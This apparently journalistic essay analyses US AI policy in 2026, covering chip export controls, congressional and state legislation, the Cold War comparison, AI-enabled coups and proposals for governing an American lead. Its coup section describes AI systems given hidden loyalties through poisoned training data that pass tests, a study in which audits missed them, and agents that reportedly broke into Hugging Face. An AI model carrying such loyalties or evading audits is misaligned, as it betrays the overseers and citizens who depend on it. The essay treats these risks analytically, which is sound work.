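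In between, on 16 November, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Exporters now need a licence for any data centre abroad that they know will supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units on the department's scale, or roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The administration had earlier dropped the diffusion rule as too broad, and the new rule restored part of it.

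From January 2025 to November 2026, the executive branch tightened export controls four times and loosened them four times, while Congress passed no law on them. A change of president explains only the end of the diffusion rule. Trump made the other reversals within his own presidency, under pressure from Nvidia, Beijing and his own officials, so a longer presidential term would not have prevented them.

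### Congress tries to fix the policy in law

Many members of Congress wanted stricter controls throughout. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The bill as introduced would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences by joint resolution. But the president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds majorities to stop a licence he wanted. Congress has a similar power over arms sales and has never blocked one with it.

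Supporters have tried to avoid the usual obstacles by adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful effort to remove the Gain AI Act from the bill. The act would have given American customers priority over Chinese customers in buying chips. Its Republican sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at a hearing in December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

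The second attempt has gone better. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include three measures in the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable, and the Match Act would extend restrictions to more chipmaking equipment. The scandal helped, but the plan predates it. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that Congress was moving to put the three measures into the bill.

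Congress had not voted on the final text as of early December. If it becomes law, the next president will find it harder to offer China Blackwell chips in a deal, but the law would do less than its supporters suggest. The H200 is a generation older than Blackwell, so the president could apparently still decide whether to sell it. Trump also says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mostly hold him to his current position. In 18 months, quarterly sales of compute would grow fourfold, and Blackwell would no longer be close to the best chip available.

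Opponents argue that a lasting ban might be a mistake. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the strongest objection is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. If that is right, Congress could take years to repeal a ban it had written into law, whereas a president could reverse an executive ban in a day.

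### State laws and attempts to override them

The states are a second source of policy that Washington doesn't control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require them to report incidents within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, the state's legislators can regulate much of the country's frontier AI development without Congress.

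Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but a president can't override state law just by announcing a policy without a statute or a rule that a statute authorises. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal policy already overrides some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures was a statute.

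Pressure can change state AI laws even without a federal statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. EPIC, a civil liberties group, says the new version drops important testing requirements. Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law that the technology industry had asked him to veto.

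The industry wants one set of national rules because state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA, its trade group. CCIA estimates that national rules would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption, but the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Its stronger argument is that state laws can be contradictory. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gives the example of states that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they would need to do it.

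Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered in June. It became the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the present rate, quarterly sales of compute would grow 16-fold in those three years. In November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte has not yet agreed to it.

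### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This lets them hold hearings, issue subpoenas and reject Trump's nominees. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) quotes Trump promising to become "Mr. Veto", though he expects to make deals eventually. A united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, and four in the Senate to end debate on most bills.

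Some Democrats want to change the aim of American AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Trump would almost certainly veto it, but a president elected in 2028 might not. Within a few years, the United States could therefore switch from trying to win the race to AGI to trying to stop it.

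The election may affect the states sooner. Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30, and they took full control of government in six more states. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which can slow construction whichever party runs the White House. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

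### The Cold War record

The same political system kept one broad policy towards the Soviet Union for more than four decades. Nine presidents, from Truman to the first George Bush, tried to contain Soviet power. Containment began under a divided government. In 1947 and 1948 a Republican Congress approved a Democratic president's aid to Greece and Turkey, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Western Europe, and the National Security Act, which created the CIA and the National Security Council. The Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty by 82 votes to 13 in 1949. Control of nuclear weapons passed from one president to the next without any dispute over who could order their use.

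Export controls also lasted. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of sensitive technology to Communist countries through a committee called CoCom.

Policy was less steady in its details. In *Strategies of Containment* (1982), the historian John Lewis Gaddis shows that administrations alternated between resisting Soviet pressure wherever it appeared and responding only where and how it suited the United States. Export policy could also reverse quickly. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but he gave up that November after allied governments defied him. That reversal looks much like those of 2025, but containment survived it because both parties still agreed on the goal.

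| What made policy last | In the Cold War | In AI policy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the parties | Contain the Soviet Union | Keep the best chips from China, but no agreement on how to use a lead |
| Statutes | National Security Act and export control laws | The 2018 export law, which leaves most choices to the president, and three measures awaiting a vote |
| Permanent agencies | Defense Department, CIA, Atomic Energy Commission | Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI, but no agency with general power over AI |
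| Treaties | North Atlantic Treaty | None on chips or frontier models |

AI policy's main source of stability is agreement between the parties, at least about chips. Its institutions provide less stability. The Bureau's workload has grown much faster than its budget since 2010, and a new president could dissolve the Super Intelligence Force or drop the voluntary White House Accord without asking Congress.

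Containment also had little institutional support in early 1947, so this can change. Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey in March 1947, and the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty 25 months later. Quarterly sales of AI compute would grow about sevenfold in that time. Washington could probably build comparable institutions for AI, but the technology would be changing much faster than the Soviet army did.

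If Congress writes exact limits into a statute, they soon go out of date, but if it lets officials update them, a president can use the same discretion to reverse the policy. This choice is harder for AI than it was for tanks or machine tools. During the Cold War, Congress mostly chose discretion, which worked because successive presidents wanted roughly the same thing.

The Cold War precedent therefore makes it plausible that the United States could keep the best chips from China for decades, as it kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union. Containment never required agreement on how to govern the Soviet Union, but to dominate other countries, presidents of both parties would have to agree on what to demand and how much force to use, and Congress would have to keep paying for it.

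Changes in policy may also affect how the United States uses its lead more than whether it keeps it. The American share of new AI compute rose from about 60 per cent in 2022 to 78 per cent in early 2026, and private companies kept buying chips through every reversal in export policy.

### Is it a good thing that America can't hold a course?

Some people would consider it a merit of the American system that it makes sustained domination difficult. In a 1926 dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the framers of the Constitution separated powers to prevent their arbitrary use, not to make government efficient. Foreigners have more reason than Americans to value this protection, because they can't vote out a president who tries to rule them. An elected opposition can end a costly foreign project, as Congress helped to do in Vietnam by cutting off money for the war.

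These checks could also make the United States safer. A rival that expects Congress or the next president to abandon any attempt at domination has less reason to bomb American data centres first. But changes of government also weaken any American promise of restraint, and treaties help only partly. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress, although a 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without an Act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

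Veto players are also much better at ending a long campaign than at stopping a short one. Congress took years to force an end to the fighting in Vietnam. A president with an overwhelming AI advantage might need only weeks to disable a rival's networks or weapons, and could act before Congress discussed it.

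## Would the lead weaken the checks on those who hold it?

One worry is that a person or small group could use the AI lead to escape the political system's control entirely. A president who could disable a rival country's networks before Congress met could act just as fast at home. Sceptics of American dominance, by contrast, mostly expect the political system to keep changing course.

### Why rulers have needed other people

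A ruler needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to follow orders, enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, it attributed the failure of martial law partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties half-heartedly.

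Suppose a plot needs n people, and each cooperates with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that all of them cooperate is

P = cⁿ

If each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of going along with a plot, one that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of getting them all, while one that needs three has an 86 per cent chance. In practice, people watch each other, so their choices aren't independent. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. People who would have refused can therefore quickly join in, but a plotter still has to convince many people that the plot will succeed.

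Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains how automation could remove the check that subordinates place on their commanders. Senior officers give broad orders, such as taking an island, and their subordinates break these down into smaller ones. At every step, someone can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it as plainly illegal. The US Air Force is now developing drones that follow a crewed aircraft and replace the human wingmen who could have refused. A lead drone could later direct the others, and a further system could direct several groups. In the extreme case, only the human at the top would remain. According to Torges, the danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

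Refusal could also lose its power without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people largely because they needed them. More than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes on individuals, so the government has a strong interest in Americans having jobs. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, even if elections continued on schedule.

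### How AI could shift power to a few people

The fullest account of a deliberate seizure of power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group take over even an established democracy.

A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. He might defend this as ordinary discipline, since officials are supposed to follow the elected president. But human officials also swear to uphold the Constitution, and courts can imprison them for breaking the law. If the AI systems had no comparable duty, they would obey the leader more completely than human staff ever did.

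Someone who builds AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty. The systems would behave normally in tests and daily use, but would side with their secret master when it mattered. Copies of one model would all have the same loyalty, and a model that helped to train its successor could pass the loyalty on. The government might install the systems in its army without knowing who they were loyal to.

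Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems could shift power to a few officials or executives, even if the systems had no special loyalty to them. They would have far better planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons research than anyone trying to stop them. The size of the lead matters most, because other groups that get equally good AI within weeks may be able to expose or counter an attempt to seize power.

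### Presidents, company leaders and officers

A president who tried to seize power with AI would start with the most advantages. He already commands the armed forces, appoints the heads of agencies and can call his orders lawful, so he may never need AI systems with a hidden loyalty to him. Such an attempt is usually called a self-coup, in which an elected leader uses his office to remove the limits on it.

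The head of an AI company has better access to the models but commands no troops. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's output. An executive would need the government's cooperation or would have to corrupt systems the government had come to depend on. A military faction may control weapons, but its AI comes from outside suppliers, and other parts of the armed forces could fight back.

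nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by a pseudonymous author, puts rough numbers on these routes. It gives a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

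The estimates are partly guesses and partly the output of a simple model whose inputs are also guesses, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. The two highest-ranked routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader working with a top AI company. An American lead makes the first less likely, but the stronger the lead, the more capability such a partnership would have.

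### How American checks depend on refusal

The table sorts the main American checks by what would be left of them if AI did most of the government's work.

| Check | Who has to refuse | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| Military law | Soldiers and officers | Little, unless the AI also refuses illegal orders |
| Courts | Officials who obey judges over the president | Rulings, but perhaps nobody to enforce them |
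| Federalism | Governors, state police and election officials | Much, if states keep their own staff and systems |
| Divided military command | Commanders of separate forces | Some protection against a faction, little against a president |
| Elections | Local officials who count votes, and guards who stop obeying the loser | A legal end to the president's term |
| Competing laboratories | Nobody, while rivals own comparable models and chips | Most of it, until one company is far ahead or the government merges them |

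Federal judges rely on marshals to enforce their orders, and the marshals work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. This arrangement still works when officials accept rulings against them. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago over the governor's objections, and by the end of the month he had announced that the troops would leave. That is good evidence that courts and states can still restrain a president, but we can't infer from it what a president with an obedient automated force would do.

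The president can't dismiss state officials who refuse him. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" enough votes to overturn his defeat there, and the secretary refused. Federal officials are easier to replace. In 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. Public anger then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. A president who could give such orders to an AI system wouldn't need to find a willing official.

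A president's term ends automatically at noon on 20 January. But if he stayed in the White House, he would lose power only if people stopped following his orders.

Of the checks on those who hold the lead, competition among laboratories depends least on individual courage. Several companies have enough chips to build frontier models, and none of them could easily stop the others. An intelligence explosion or a single national project could end that balance.

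### Would the AI be capable and obedient enough?

The United States in 2026 is far from the conditions in the coup scenarios. Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* describes GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that offers AI models to over 3 million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. These tools mostly help with office work and don't replace the officers who would have to order an attack on Congress. If armed forces adopt AI as slowly as hospitals and factories do, people's refusal to carry out a coup could remain a strong check for decades.

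Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks many people underestimate how hard it is to seize military power. He is writing about AI systems that act against their owners, so only part of his argument applies to human plotters. A company's leaders would face many of the same obstacles as rogue AI, since they too would start without an army, but the argument applies less to a president, who already has one.

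The assumption that AI would obey the plotters may be the weaker one for now. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, a reader argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, because they could hardly have people supervise it as it did so. That would make it very easy for a disloyal system to take power for itself. No sensible plotter would trust his life to systems like the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

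This protection would disappear if researchers made AI reliable. Reliable AI would reduce the danger that humans lose control, but it would also give plotters the dependable followers they lack. It would be better to make AI reliable and also decide in advance what it should refuse to do.

AI might also strengthen the people outside government. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. He also describes a bad scenario in which a government watches everyone. Better-informed voters would help against a gradual loss of freedom, but they could do less about a coup that took a few hours.

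Most of the detailed research on these risks comes from a few organisations. A LessWrong essay also called *Extreme power concentration* names Forethought as the main one and lists two smaller groups. Many of the papers share authors or assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The most direct safeguard is to give AI some of the independence that human soldiers and officials have. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. The law could impose duties on agents without giving them the rights of a person. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them any public power.

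In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines the legal idea of law-following AI and whether developers could make it work, and finds a partial model for the idea in Spanish law. The technical problem looks harder, because an AI system might obey the law in every test and still break it later.

Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, warns that once AI refuses illegal orders, it becomes critical who decides what the law requires. If the AI accepted the executive branch's own legal opinions, a president could change its behaviour by appointing new lawyers. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved brutal interrogation methods in a memo that the department withdrew two years later, and an AI that deferred to the memo would have helped with those interrogations. If the AI instead relied on its own reading of the law, whoever trained it would gain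 influence over the government.

Legal orders can also have intolerable results. A president might lawfully dismiss officials, pardon allies and declare emergencies until little restrained him. An AI that followed only the letter of the law would help with every step. But an AI that refused lawful orders because they concentrated power would be overruling an elected president, and it would sometimes be wrong.

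Theo Lipsky, an army officer who teaches at West Point, raises a similar problem in a War on the Rocks article summarised by Lebanon24. He compares the US Constitution with the one Anthropic wrote for Claude, and finds that Anthropic's mostly states values and lacks strict rules on who may decide what. He suggests either adding military rules to existing models as operating instructions or, more ambitiously in his view, training special models on a code written by officers and developers together. The second option would probably make the models' behaviour more consistent, but it would also let the Pentagon help write the limits on its own power.

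### Which safeguards exist in December 2026?

The table shows how far the main proposals have got.

| Safeguard | Law | Company policy | Military procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unlawful orders | No general federal requirement | Some general rules for models | Pentagon seeks "any lawful use" |
| Published rules of behaviour | California requires safety plans | OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules | Military models may follow different ones |
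| Audits for hidden loyalties | No specific requirement | Voluntary | No public standard |
| Shared access to the best AI | No right for Congress or the courts | Developers choose | Several suppliers for office tools |
| Whistleblower protection | California law and older federal laws | Varies | Covers many contractors, but not intelligence work |

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude must not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's generally available models. In its published rules, OpenAI opposes using its models to weaken civic participation. Both companies can change their rules, and outsiders can't check whether a secret model follows them.

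The Pentagon's contract terms don't forbid a model from refusing illegal orders. But a future defence secretary might use the appeals court's reasoning in the Anthropic case to exclude a supplier whose model refused an order the secretary considered legal.

Hidden loyalties in an AI model are hard to find from outside. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested whether auditors could find loyalties built into models of three sizes without seeing the models' inner workings. Detection was low overall, though it improved when the auditors knew whom the model served. Checking the training data worked much better, reliably identifying the poisoned examples. Auditors therefore need access to data that companies treat as secret, but a company head who had planted a loyalty could give them a copy with the poisoned examples removed.

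The White House Accord does little to provide that access. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. A board might catch a disloyal engineer, but it would be much less likely to catch a chief executive who controlled the board.

In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that several branches of government should have the best AI. *Liberty by Design* argues that new laws alone could not restrain an executive branch with superintelligence, so Congress and the courts would need AI to supervise it. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches for $1 in August 2025, but that offer covered its ordinary products. For restricted models, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* objects that developers decide who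 gets access without clear rules or democratic accountability. But sharing such models more widely would give thieves more places to steal them from.

Whistleblowers could reveal what audits miss. California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on severe safety risks, but it defines those risks by harms such as mass deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A hidden loyalty that had not yet hurt anyone might not qualify. Government staff can go to inspectors general, officials who investigate their own agencies. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Whistleblowing also depends on people who could notice a plot and refuse to take part, and a laboratory that automates its research will employ fewer of them.

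### The cost of making the lead easier to use

A government that hopes to use an AI lead against a rival will want its systems to act together and obey quickly. Torges expects a fully integrated force to act extraordinarily quickly and coherently. Anyone who seized command of that force would gain the same abilities.

The person who controls an automated American army might not be American. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyberattack could let the attacker take control of an automated army, not just disable it. If China could do this, it would not need to match the American force.

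Dividing the force among separate command systems would limit the damage if one were captured. Suppose each system has a 5 per cent chance of falling to a plotter or a foreign hacker. A force that depends on one system then has a 5 per cent chance of being lost entirely. If the force is split into five equal parts with separate systems, the chance of losing at least one part rises to 23 per cent, but the chance of losing three or more falls to about 0.1 per cent. The benefit disappears if all five systems run the same flawed model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon already uses several suppliers for GenAI.mil, which offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Dividing weapons and command systems in the same way, however, would make them slower to coordinate.

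Commanders have good reasons to accept such divisions, and codes that prove an order is genuine, because both protect their own control. But Torges expects them to resist any rule that lets someone else block their orders. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent. American launch crews need two people to act together, but the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and no president has given up that power.

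Moving control from companies to the government would not remove the risk of abuse. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CBS that he worried a single government "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could", as quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He has an interest in keeping his company independent, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports his point. If Washington could force every laboratory to hand over an unrestricted model, it could use the American lead against China more easily, but a president planning to stay in power would need the same authority.

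## What arrangements have been proposed for governing an American lead?

Congress, the courts and the voters can restrain an American president, but they represent Americans. People elsewhere would feel the effects of an American lead but have no vote on how Washington used it. Since 2024, officials, AI companies and researchers have proposed several ways to govern such a lead. Some proposals would leave every decision to Washington, while others would share control with allies, make a deal with China or slow AI development.

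### Selling American AI to allies

The Trump administration wants to keep control of the lead and sell American AI products to friendly countries. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the department chooses which packages get priority for government loans and diplomatic support. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration by the United States and its partners that they will protect the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign.

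The US government decides who can buy American AI products. Allies get the best ones, sometimes with help to pay for them, and China gets older ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department checks on foreign buyers through export licences, which smugglers have often evaded, but buyers have no way to check on the US government.

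Little in this arrangement binds the current president or the next one. An executive order created the exports programme, so another can end it, and Pax Silica is not a treaty. The chip rule of 16 November 2026 required licences for sales to Singapore, although Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration. Four days later, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforces that, his exports programme will lose one of its main products.

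The main objection is that dependence on American AI gives Washington a way to punish the countries that rely on it. Defenders can answer that these countries would otherwise depend on China, and that American companies would lose customers everywhere if Washington cut one off without good reason. That answer is fairly strong while American products are clearly better, but it gets weaker as Chinese open-weight models improve, because nobody can switch those off.

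### How allies see their dependence

Some allies already have an example in mind of the risk of relying on American technology. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product, which is much easier than replacing a frontier model would be.

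Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that more middle powers now see the need to cooperate, and recommends that Britain help them do so.

Britain can't compete with the United States or China in compute or number of developers, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) points out, so it is trying to gain influence through rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes his four safeguards: people should be able to intervene in AI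 systems, developers should report incidents, independent experts should assess the companies, and the public should benefit. Britain has something to offer because its AI Security Institute already tests American models and plans to publish draft technical standards. But the compact needs American and Chinese approval. A Greek account of a Politico report says that few people know what form the compact would take, and that Burnham will probably start with private talks instead of a public proposal.

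Middle powers have more bargaining power through the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. According to The National, a new American measure to limit China's access to chips has met opposition in the Netherlands. If these countries acted together, the US government would have to take their interests into account. But most of them also rely on American military protection, and each could gain by making a separate deal.

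### A coalition of democracies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious alliance, which he called an "entente", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A group of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, develop powerful AI quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting the coalition. Eventually even the strongest adversary would do better by accepting the offer than by competing.

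In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies time to develop AI more carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Anthropic, Amodei's company, makes an argument similar to his in a post with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens export controls and stops distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington does nothing, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic thinks China is more likely to cooperate on safety if America keeps its lead.

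The entente essay doesn't explain how members would vote. In practice the United States would have most of the influence, because it has about 72 per cent of recent AI compute and China has 10 per cent. Even if every country except China joined, the United States would own or host 80 per cent of the coalition's compute (72 / 90). Without a treaty or a statute, the next president could keep the military advantage and stop sharing the benefits.

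It would be difficult to check how other countries used those benefits. Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology. India later made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country with access to the coalition's AI could likewise train its own model on the AI's outputs or use the AI to develop weapons.

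The physicist Max Tegmark objected in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that nobody knows how to control AI of the kind Amodei describes, so democracies could win the race and still lose power to their own machines. China might also read the plan as an ultimatum and race harder, or try to sabotage American projects, as the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts. Amodei replies that autocracies would keep developing AI anyway, and that a large lead would let democracies take more care. But a lead would allow more care only if the leader stopped racing once ahead, and the entente has no rule requiring that.

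### A jointly owned project

An international project would give other countries votes as well as products. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), base their version on Intelsat, which built the first worldwide satellite communications system. They prefer this model to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because they expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses.

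The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Each member's votes depended on its investment, and the American company Comsat started with about 61 per cent. Important decisions required Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 per cent of all votes. Comsat could therefore block any of these decisions, but needed about a third of the other members' votes to pass one. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik.

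An AGI project of this kind would train the most advanced systems for all its members and sell access to those systems. Allies would get votes and a share of the profits, and rivals could join on the same terms or go without access. Members could verify what happened inside the project by placing their own staff there. They would still have to inspect large data centres in every member country to make sure that nobody trained a stronger model outside the project.

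Intelsat also shows that such an organisation can outlast a government. The United States joined by executive agreement, without a treaty vote in the Senate, yet remained a member under eight presidents until Intelsat became a private company in 2001. But a president would have a stronger motive to take over an AGI project's data centres on American soil, since this might secure the most powerful technology in the world, while leaving Intelsat would have gained only some satellites. Members could reduce the temptation by putting half the chips in other countries, but Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the US government would accept this.

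MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the United States has reason to share control of AI even though it leads, because it gained more from Intelsat than it would have by acting alone. It got a worldwide network and other countries' money while keeping a majority of the votes in the early years. A joint AGI project could also secure the Dutch machines and Asian chips that American developers need. The comparison is weakest on timing, because Congress had created Comsat only two years before Intelsat, so no established satellite business stood in the way. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, already sell their models around the world, and their shareholders would have to give up companies worth enormous sums.

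### Agreed limits with China

The United States could instead agree with China on limits for both countries. Their officials discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade talks. Trump did not seem eager to go further. Before receiving Xi Jinping that week, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

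The summit nevertheless produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep them under human control (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)).

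Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The Czech outlet also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding covers more weapons but is just as vague.

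Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November but gave no details. A day earlier he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if he wants rules that he and Xi make by themselves. It is unclear whether the dialogue's separate session planned for November took place. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

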